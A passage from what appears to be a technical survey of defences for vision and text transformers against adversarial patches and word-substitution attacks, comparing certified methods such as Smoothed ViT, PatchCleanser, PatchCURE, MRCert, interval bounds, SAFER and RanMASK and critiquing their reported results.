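In an unaltered image, hiding the most attended patch would often hide an attention sink, and a threshold works only if altered patches attract more attention than sinks do. An attacker who knows about the threshold can also try to keep attention to the altered patches below it, for example by reversing the sign of Patch-Fool's attention term. This might weaken the attack only slightly, since that term added little to the damage. But patches made with the ordinary loss may draw attention as a side effect, and suppressing that attention could weaken the attack more.

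### Scrambling unusual tokens

*STRAP-ViT* judges tokens by their content, before the first attention layer. It applies a softmax to each token's vector to get a probability distribution $p$, and compares this with $q$, the average distribution at the same position in clean images. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

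where the entropy $H$ measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The divergence is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are equal and about 0.69 if they do not overlap at all. For $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.9, 0.1)$, it is 0.10.

The defence scrambles the $K$ tokens with the largest divergence, where $K$ is 2, 4 or 8. It randomly picks one or more of three operations and applies them in random order. The operations limit extreme values, shrink and shift the vector, or apply another softmax. The randomness should stop an attacker from preparing for one particular change. There are only 15 possible sequences, so an attacker could train a patch against all of them, but the defender can also randomise the settings of each operation.

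On ImageNet, a patch of 40 by 40 pixels (3.2% of the image) cut ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%. With the defence, accuracy was 78.8% under the same attack and 80.1% without an attack. The attacker knew the model but had not designed the patch to defeat the defence. An adaptive attack, which trained the patch through the defence's random operations and kept its divergence within the range of clean tokens, lowered accuracy by up to 15% from the clean baseline. *STRAP-ViT* gives no detailed results for the adaptive attack, although this is the most important test of the defence.

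Other parts of the evidence are doubtful. The defence is supposed to scramble tokens covering at least half of the patch, but two tokens can cover at most 32% of a 40 by 40 patch. In the tests with several patches, every number in three of the four sets of results is identical to those for a different, single-patch attack. One reported accuracy is 100.3%.

*STRAP-ViT* also compares its 78.8% with 39% for Smoothed ViT and 62.1% for PatchCleanser, two certified defences. This comparison does not show which defence is stronger, because the two lower figures are guaranteed against any patch of 32 by 32 pixels, while 78.8% was measured against one attack.

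### Filtering the pixels

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) filters the image before it reaches the transformer. The filter replaces each pixel's colour with a weighted median of the surrounding colours $x_j$, which is the colour $z$ that minimises $\sum_j w_j \lVert z - x_j \rVert$, where $w_j$ are the weights. It computes this median in windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels on each side and blends the results, giving more weight to windows whose colours agree. This smooths out colours that do not fit their surroundings without identifying which tokens are suspicious. The filtered image then goes through the voting scheme of Smoothed ViT.

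The attacks used LaVAN, a 2018 method for making small patches of visible noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Altered patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Smoothed ViT, robust | Filtered-ViT, "clean" | Smoothed ViT, "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2 | 43.8 | 85.1 | 77.8 |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3 | 31.2 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| One, 4% of the image | 36.7 | 35.3 | 67.5 | 64.7 |

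The filter helped much more against four small patches than against one large patch with the same total area, probably because its windows are small. A patch covering 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, and more than half of its pixels have only altered pixels within a 7-pixel window around them. In a patch covering 4%, this is true of about three quarters of the pixels. The filter can blur the pattern at these pixels but cannot recover the original colours.

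The weights $w_j$ are also larger for pixels that receive more attention, which could help a patch designed to attract attention. Removing this attention weighting lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points, so the weighting helped against LaVAN patches, but LaVAN does not target attention. Khanal and colleagues do not report whether they made the patches with the filter in place, so the results may not hold against an attacker who knows about the filter. They define clean accuracy as accuracy on unaltered images, yet the figure they report falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as they add patches, so 79.8% is probably not the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

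### Voting over narrow bands

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) adapts a voting scheme that Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. The classifier receives a copy of the image with everything hidden except a vertical band of $s$ columns, usually 19, and votes for a class. It repeats this for a band starting at every column, wrapping around from the right edge to the left. An image 224 pixels wide therefore produces 224 votes, and the class with the most votes wins. Salman and colleagues trained the classifier on such bands because an ordinary classifier would rarely have been trained on images with so little visible.

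Suppose an adversarial patch occupies $m$ columns, from $a$ to $a + m - 1$. A band starting at column $i$ ends at column $i + s - 1$. It overlaps the patch only if $i$ is between $a - s + 1$ and $a + m - 1$, so the number of bands that the patch can touch is

$$\Delta = m + s - 1$$

In the worst case, the attacker takes all $\Delta$ votes from the winning class $c$ and gives them to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by $2\Delta$. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the prediction is safe when, for every other class $c'$,

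$$n_c > n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

A patch 32 columns wide can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes to be safe. If the vote is 170 to 54, the attacker can at most narrow it to 120 to 104, and the answer stays the same. If it is 160 to 64, the attacker might turn it into 110 to 114.

The proof holds for any classifier, even if the attacker knows everything about it, because a patch that captures all the attention in one band still cannot affect bands that exclude it. The patch's height does not matter, so a certificate against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels (2% of the image) also covers a patch that fills 32 whole columns (14%).

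*Certified accuracy* is the share of images for which the answer is correct and provably safe. Salman and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets of similar size, using bands of 19 columns. The Wide ResNet has 101 layers. Accuracies are in per cent, and times are for 1,024 images.

| Model | No attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
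| ResNet-18 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 16.9 | 39.8 s |
| ViT-T | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 6.8 s |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 s |

The transformer was better in every pair, although ordinary transformers are usually easier to fool with one small patch than convolutional networks. But the 19-column width favoured the ViTs. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on bands of 37 columns, its certified accuracy against a 2% patch rose from 18% to 27%, only 6 points below ViT-S at the best width for ViT-S. The ViTs also started from DeiT's weights and the ResNets from standard ones, so differences in pretraining may explain part of the remaining gap.

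### Why transformers suit this defence

A ViT can skip the hidden parts of the image by dropping the tokens that are completely hidden. It drops them after adding the position vectors, so the remaining tokens still carry their positions and the answer barely changes. A visible band 19 pixels wide overlaps two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, which leaves 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. With 28 tokens, attention compares 1/49 as many pairs, and the layers that process each token separately need a seventh of the computation.

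A ResNet has to process the hidden pixels as well as the visible ones. Its filters mix the two along the edges of the band, and it needs many layers to connect the top of the band with the bottom. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT is more robust than ResNet to natural damage to many image patches, which also suggests that transformers are good at using what remains visible.

Voting is still slow. The smoothed ViT-B took 31.5 seconds to classify a batch that the ordinary model classified in 0.95 seconds. Using only every tenth band cut this to 3.2 seconds and lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 38.3% to 36.9%. Widening the bands to 37 columns at test time raised the smoothed ViT-B's ordinary accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% with almost no loss of certified accuracy, even though the winning class then needs a lead of more than 136 votes to be certified. That is still more than eight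 points below the ordinary ViT-B's 81.8%.

### Covering the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, published in 2022, loses much less accuracy because it hides only a small part of the image at a time. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch of the assumed size. It classifies the image with each mask in turn and returns the unmasked image's answer if every masked answer matches it. If a mask changes the answer, the method adds each of the other masks in turn, and accepts the new answer only if none of them changes it. If no mask passes this test, the method keeps the original answer.

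A prediction is certified if it is correct on the clean image under every pair of masks, because the attacker then cannot get a wrong answer accepted. Let $M$ be the mask that covers the attacker's patch. With $M$ in place, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the answer is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If another mask produces a wrong answer, adding $M$ restores the correct one, so that mask fails its test.

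PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this work by applying the masks partway through the network. In the early layers, each token attends only to tokens in its own small group, so a patch cannot affect tokens outside the groups it touches. If each group is one column of 14 tokens, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can affect at most three columns, or 42 of the 196 tokens. PatchCURE runs these layers once, then masks the resulting tokens in different ways and reruns only the remaining layers for each mask.

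The next table gives Xiang and colleagues' results against a single patch that covers 2% of an ImageNet photograph and can be anywhere in it. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on a small square of the image, here 17 pixels wide.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser with ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
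| PatchCURE, ViT-B, masks after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, ViT-B, masks after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust version | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

The version that masks after layer 9 uses groups of two token columns instead of one, so its certified accuracy is no higher than the faster version's. When it masks after the last layer, PatchCURE is almost as fast as an undefended ViT and certifies more images than Smoothed ViT. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 14 points higher, but it is about 90 times slower.

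The ViT version of PatchCURE was 11 percentage points more accurate than the convolutional version on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy was only three points higher. Xiang and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its robustness to masking. However, they started the ViTs from weights trained to fill in hidden image patches and trained the convolutional networks from scratch. The robustness may therefore come from the pretraining instead of from attention.

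### Certifying an image that may already be altered

Researchers usually calculate certified accuracy on clean test images, but a user receives an image that may already contain a patch and wants to know whether to trust the answer for it. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE cannot certify an image whose patch has changed the ordinary model's answer. They require the model to give the same answer for every masked version as for the unmasked image, but when a mask covers the patch, the model returns to the answer it gave before the patch was added.

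*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using more masks. If no pair of masks changes the answer, MRCert treats the image as harmless and returns that answer. Otherwise, it looks for a mask that, once applied, gives an answer that no two further masks change, which suggests that the first mask has covered a single patch. It issues a certificate if adding one more mask also leaves the answer unchanged, for a total of three masks in the harmless case and four in the other. If the image contains at most one patch of the assumed size, a certificate guarantees that MRCert would give the same answer for the clean image. That answer can still be wrong if the model misclassifies the clean image.

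Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs for each patch size. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of images with a correct and certified answer, both in per cent.

| Images | PatchCURE | MRCert |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, certified against 16 by 16 pixels | 81.6 / 63.5 | 81.3 / 57.8 |
| Clean, certified against 32 by 32 pixels | 81.4 / 53.4 | 81.3 / 39.5 |
| Attacked with a 16 by 16 patch | 67.6 / 12.8 | 62.4 / 44.2 |
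| Attacked with a 32 by 32 patch | 62.2 / 0.0 | 49.0 / 24.8 |

PatchCURE is still the better choice for getting as many correct answers as possible. On images with the larger patch, it was right 13 percentage points more often than MRCert, but it gave users no way to tell which answers to trust. It certified only a few attacked images, all of which the ordinary model classified correctly despite the patch. MRCert certified a correct answer for 35.1% of the images that the ordinary model misclassified because of a 16 by 16 patch.

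For comparison, Attention-Fool reduced an undefended ViT-B to 0.1% accuracy with a 16 by 16 patch in a fixed corner. PatchCURE's result means that no patch of this size, anywhere in the image, can reduce its accuracy on these test images below 63.5%.

MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

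### Larger patches, and more than one

Masking defences have to assume a patch size and shape in advance, because the proof fails if a patch extends beyond every mask. With voting, the defender does not need to choose a size before classifying the image. For example, with bands of 19 columns, a lead of 150 votes certifies the answer against any patch up to 56 columns wide.

Most of these certificates cover only one patch. Two patches of 32 by 32 pixels can touch 100 bands, so the winner would need a lead of more than 200 out of 224 votes. Four patches that each cover 1% of the image can touch 164 bands if they are far enough apart, so the required lead would be larger than the total number of votes. A vote over 19-column bands therefore cannot certify any image against four such patches in arbitrary positions.

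Khanal and colleagues put their four patches in the corners of the image, where they are much easier to defend against. The bands wrap around from one edge to the other, so the left and right corners count as neighbours and the four patches together touch only about 64 bands. If Filtered-ViT votes over columns, its 46.3% robust accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would handle four patches spread across the image.

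Masking has a similar problem. *PatchCensor* (2021), a certified defence for transformers that also covers only one patch, notes that hiding several patches at once may take too many combinations of masks. Under PatchCleanser's method, an answer is safe against two patches if it stays the same under every combination of four masks. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues found that this held for 38.7% of clean images with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 15.6% with patches of 32 by 32. Neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence they tested could certify a single image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

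These certificates do not cover the scattered-pixel attack, because an attacker who can choose any 256 pixels can alter at least one in every band and at least one outside any mask. They also do not cover faint changes to the whole image.

### Verifying an ordinary network

Verification tries to prove that a network is safe as it stands, whereas voting and masking add a procedure around the classifier and prove that the combination is safe. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into groups of pixels and lets the attacker change at most $k$ groups, each by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$. This is the block-sparse budget that Joshi and colleagues used, with a limit on the change to each block. The verifier searches for the largest amount by which a chosen wrong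 class could outscore the correct one. If that amount cannot be positive, no attack within the budget can make the network score that class above the correct one.

Searching over every choice of groups is slow. Nakagawa and colleagues replace the choice with a limit on the total change,

$$\sum_g \lVert x_g - x_g^* \rVert_2 \le k\epsilon$$

where $x_g^*$ and $x_g$ are the pixels of group $g$ before and after the attack. The new limit permits every attack that the original budget permits, and some others. With $k = 1$, for example, the attacker may also change two groups by half of $\epsilon$ each. A proof under the new limit therefore holds for the original problem, but a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists.

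In the largest speed test, this reduced the time from 116 seconds to 0.08 seconds. In a smaller network, it raised the calculated worst case by only 0.34% on average. On an adversarially trained network, the method verified 91 of 100 handwritten digits, compared with 70 for the best earlier method. But on one deeper network with ordinary training, it verified 69 digits, while two earlier methods verified 84.

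This is far from a guarantee for a vision transformer. The speed test used images of 5 by 5 pixels and a network with two layers of 20 units. The digit tests used images of 28 by 28 pixels, groups of four pixels, and one wrong class. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can change all four pixels in a group by at most 0.05 each on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a patch attack can replace them completely. All the networks were fully connected and used ReLU, so extending the method to transformers would require bounding the softmax and the query-key products.

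## Defending text transformers against word substitution

An attacker who must choose each replacement from a list of synonyms can produce only a finite number of texts, but far too many to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions per IMDB film review. A defender can train the classifier on some of these texts, try to recognise them when they arrive, or prove something about all of them at once.

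### Training on altered texts

Applying adversarial training to text as it is applied to images would mean running a word substitution attack on each training sentence, which is slow. Jia and colleagues rejected it for this reason and instead added four copies of each training review with random word substitutions. This raised a CNN's accuracy under a genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Random copies are quick to generate, but they rarely include the combinations an attacker would find.

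A faster method perturbs the word embeddings. One gradient computation shows how to move every word's vector to raise the loss, and the model trains on the moved vectors. The moved vectors usually don't match any word's, so the model may learn to resist changes that no attacker could make. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a method that only moves vectors towards those of real words. Other methods replace each word's vector only with a weighted average of the vectors for the word and its synonyms. If "clever" is at (1.0, 0.8) and "crafty" is at (0.9, 0.1), the model may train on their midpoint, (0.95, 0.45).

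*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares several such methods on BERT. The table gives accuracy on IMDB in per cent.

| Training method | Limit on the moved vectors | No attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not applicable | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| PGD-K | any direction | 93.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | any direction | 93.0 | 29.0 |
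| FreeLB++ | any direction, wider search | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| DNE | averages of synonyms | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| ASCC | averages of synonyms | 87.8 | 19.4 |

Moving the vectors in any direction improved accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point. Restricting the moves to synonyms lowered it by two to four points and gave no better protection, even though the attacker uses synonyms.

ASCC did much better on a CNN than on BERT, possibly because the tests used different synonym lists. The CNN kept 74.0% accuracy under PWWS, another synonym attack, compared with 0.6% after ordinary training, though its accuracy without an attack fell from 89.7% to 84.8%. Bouri and Saoud describe synonym sets of eight close neighbours per word for the CNN tests, but for BERT they used TextFooler's own settings, which allow many more candidates. A model trained on a short list may have little protection against words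 outside it.

### Looking for replaced words

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model that already knows how to spot replacements. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, learned its general knowledge of English by reading sentences in which another network had swapped some tokens, and judging which ones were original. RTD-Guard uses it without further training:

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
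2. The detector hides the five most suspicious tokens behind a mask token.
3. It runs the classifier on the text before and after masking, and squares the change in the probability of the class predicted at first.
4. If the result exceeds 0.09, which means a change of more than 0.3, it flags the text as an attack.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's answer changed from science and technology to world news, which it gave a probability of 0.54. After masking, it gave science and technology a probability of 0.96. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the square of that change, at least 0.25, was well above the threshold.

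Unaltered texts usually pass because their least natural-looking tokens tend to be names and rare words, which matter little to the answer. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with masking the tokens with the largest gradients. Gradient-based masking also finds the attacker's words, but in an ordinary review it hides the words that carry the sentiment, which causes false alarms.

The next table shows the share of attacks on BERT that the detector caught when set to flag 10% of unaltered texts. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on meaning and grammar.

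| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

These rates are high, but a false alarm rate of 10% would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were attacks, the detector would catch about 98 of them and also flag 990 harmless texts. However, it takes little compute. Checking 2,444 news texts took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone and 384.1 seconds for a detector that deletes each word in turn.

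None of the attacks in these tests took the detector into account. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it too and reject any substitute it flags. An attacker could also make more substitutions than necessary, so that masking five tokens would not restore the original answer. TextFooler does neither of these things. The table therefore shows only how well RTD-Guard detects existing attacks. Attacks designed to avoid it may be much harder to detect, and they have not been tested.

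### Interval bounds over every synonym

Jia and colleagues prove that a prediction is safe from synonym substitution by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. For each word, they take the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate among the word's synonyms, which gives a box containing all the synonyms. They then use the ranges of each layer's inputs to compute ranges for its outputs. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case the final ranges allow, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction.

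Consider the two-word review "clever film", with invented embeddings.

| Word | Allowed words | Range of coordinate 1 | Range of coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | clever (1.0, 0.8), smart (1.1, 0.7), crafty (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| film | film (0.3, 0.2), movie (0.5, 0.1) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Suppose the classifier adds the second coordinates, subtracts 0.2 times the first coordinates, adds 0.2, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The original text scores 0.94. The lowest score anywhere in the boxes is $0.1 + 0.1 - 0.2(1.1 + 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.08$, so the classifier labels all six possible texts positive.

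The true minimum is 0.12, for "crafty movie". The bound is lower because it combines the first coordinate of "smart" with the second coordinate of "crafty", and no word has both. With a constant of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the true minimum would be 0.02 and the bound −0.02. All six texts would still be positive, but the method could not prove it.

Training can tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the largest loss that the ranges permit. They also pass each word's vector through a learned layer before drawing the box, so that the box fits the synonyms more closely. These are the results for a CNN on IMDB, in per cent.

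| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

After training with interval bounds, the certified accuracy almost equals the accuracy under attack, so a stronger attack using the same synonyms could do little more damage. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

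Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness to word substitution, but chains of near-synonyms connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into one group, which included both "good" and "bad".

### Why interval bounds loosen in attention layers

Interval bounds work much less well with self-attention because they treat quantities that depend on each other as if they were independent. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and each token's score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The largest possible weight for either token is

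$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.88$$

and the smallest is 0.12. The two weights must sum to 1, but the intervals allow both to be 0.88. If both tokens' values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their weighted average must too. The interval calculation instead gives a range from $2 \times 0.12 \times 0.9 \approx 0.21$ to $2 \times 0.88 \times 1.1 \approx 1.94$, which is more than eight times as wide.

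The attention scores add further slack, because each is a dot product of a query and a key that are both uncertain, and the bound is computed from the worst case for each coordinate separately. Each layer passes its wider ranges to the next, so the slack builds up over BERT's 12 layers. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of SNLI examples for a model with attention, but it used attention only once, between the two sentences, and they did not test a transformer.

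Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) point out in *SAFER* that the method also does not apply to models that split words into pieces, such as BERT, because it needs one vector per word.

### Voting over random substitutions

SAFER avoids these problems by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with one drawn at random from a set of related words, and returns the classifier's most frequent answer. As with voting over bands of an image, the proof of robustness depends on how many votes an attacker can change.

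If the attacker replaces "clever" with "shrewd" and both words have the same set of random replacements, the random copies follow the same distribution as before and the attack achieves nothing. If the sets share 90% of their words, the attack can affect at most 10% of the votes. For several replaced words, the shares multiply. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set for word $i$ and the set for any of its synonyms. Then no class's share of the votes can change by more than

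$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

and the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than $2q_X$. With two words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, $q_X$ is 0.145, so the winner needs a lead of more than 29 percentage points.

The product of the overlaps shrinks quickly in a long text. If every word had an overlap of 0.99, even a unanimous vote could not certify a text with more than 68 replaceable words. SAFER can still certify long reviews because it builds the sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects fewer than 100 words, each of them gets the whole group as its set, so replacing one with a synonym changes no votes.

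The size limit on the sets involves a trade-off, as results for a CNN on IMDB show.

| Largest set | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With BERT as the classifier, certified accuracy rose to 87.35%. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate without an attack and 20.1% accurate under TextFooler. The guarantee is statistical because SAFER estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies. It is also much weaker on some data, and SAFER certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews for the CNN.

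Bouri and Saoud report a very different result for SAFER with BERT on IMDB. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 9.5%, slightly below the undefended model's 10.3%. Both results can be correct. SAFER's certificate covers synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, but TextFooler's original settings accept similarities as low as 0.7, so the attacker can use words outside it. Bouri and Saoud also do not say whether they kept SAFER's voting step or only its training on random substitutions.

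### Voting over masked copies

RanMASK needs no synonym list because it hides words instead of replacing them. It classifies many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words masked, and takes a vote. An altered word has no effect on the copies where it is masked. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.

Suppose a text has 40 words and each copy shows only four. If the attacker changes five words, the share of copies in which all five are hidden is

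$$\binom{35}{4} \Big/ \binom{40}{4} \approx 0.57$$

The attacker can therefore change at most 43% of the votes, whatever the new words are. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, certified more than half of the texts in AG's News against any change to five words, and more than half of those in SST-2 against any change to two. The method also covers misspellings.

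The certificate is strong in that it allows any replacement word, but it covers fewer changes than a typical attack makes. It covers five words, about 12% of an average AG's News text, whereas TextFooler changed 22% of the words when it attacked an undefended BERT on that dataset.

The strongest certificates also require a classifier that can work with very little text. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News as 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. The median number of certified changes rises from one to five. The counting argument above cannot justify the median of one at 40% masking, because a changed word would be visible in 60% of the copies, which is enough to reverse any vote in the worst case.

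Random masking also makes attacks look weaker than they are, because it adds noise to the probabilities that TextFooler uses to rank words. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a model with random masking resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy, and became easier to fool as it averaged more copies. Most of its measured robustness therefore came from disrupting the attacker's search. A valid certificate still holds, but accuracy under attack is a poor measure of the defence.

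### Growth bounds and the architectures they cover

Bouri and Saoud propose a different kind of proof, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. Their *growth bound matrix* $M$ contains, for every output $i$ and input $j$, a number at least as large as the derivative of that output anywhere in the input range. If the attacker changes the inputs by $\delta$, output $i$ changes by at most

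$$\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$$

Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive.

They derive the matrix for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a state space model, but not for self-attention. Their "BERT" result, 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, comes from a recurrent network that takes BERT's output vectors as input, with BERT's weights fixed. Changing one word can alter BERT's output vectors for all the other words, and the method doesn't limit how much. So although 90.6% is a good result against one attack, it doesn't guarantee that a transformer is robust.

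The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call certified accuracy on IMDB matches their models' accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of substitutions, and is not a guarantee either. Their stated 16.7-point lead over interval bounds is also the difference between two accuracies under that attack.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) extend the method to second derivatives in *S-GBT*, but only for LSTMs and CNNs. They add a curvature term to the limit above and describe the result as tighter. But the first-order limit already holds for any change within the input range, and the added term cannot be negative, so it cannot tighten the limit. Penalising curvature may still help training.

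Their headline result is 90.7% accuracy under PSO on Yahoo Answers, a topic dataset, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. The 90.7% counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Since the model's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, its accuracy under attack over all texts would be about 57%. If the earlier method's figure counts all texts, as the 2025 description suggests, the new method did about ten points worse, not 23 points better.

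### Changing the attention layer

ProTransformer limits the influence of outlying tokens. Hou and colleagues report that it improved performance under the TextFooler attack by 19.5% for BERT, 28.3% for ALBERT (a BERT variant that shares weights across layers), 16.1% for DistilBERT and 11.4% for RoBERTa (a BERT variant with longer pretraining).

These results are more convincing than the method's image results in that TextFooler uses no gradients, whereas the layer may have hidden useful gradients from the image attack. Drawing most of the attention to one token would defeat the method, but an attacker limited to synonyms has less freedom to do this. However, the layer provides no certificate of robustness, and an attacker who knows about it could make several small changes instead of one large one.

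*Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) changed attention in another way, learning a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. On SST-2, the share of attacks against ALBERT that failed rose from 7.0% to 16.4% for TextFooler and from 13.9% to 25.7% for BAE. Most attacks still succeeded, and on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often than before.

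### Attacks outside the guarantees

Interval bounds and SAFER protect only against substitutions from a fixed list. Bouri and Saoud call this unrealistic because real attackers can choose any synonym. A longer list covers more attacks, but it makes interval boxes larger and is more likely to include words that change the meaning. The classifier would then have to give the same answer even when the correct answer had changed. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, but do not test this.

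Most of these proofs also assume that the attacker replaces words without adding or removing any. An inserted word shifts all the words after it to new positions, so their boxes or random replacements no longer line up with the original text. The BAE attack can make such insertions. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work in 2019, and Bouri and colleagues still left deletions to future work in 2026. Text-CRS, a voting method from 2024, does extend certificates to insertion, deletion and reordering.

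Attacks that rewrite whole phrases are even harder to defend against, because they can change many words at once. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested the RanMASK defense on AG's News against MAYA, an attack that rewrites both phrases and single words. MAYA succeeded 78.0% of the time and reduced accuracy to 19.8%.
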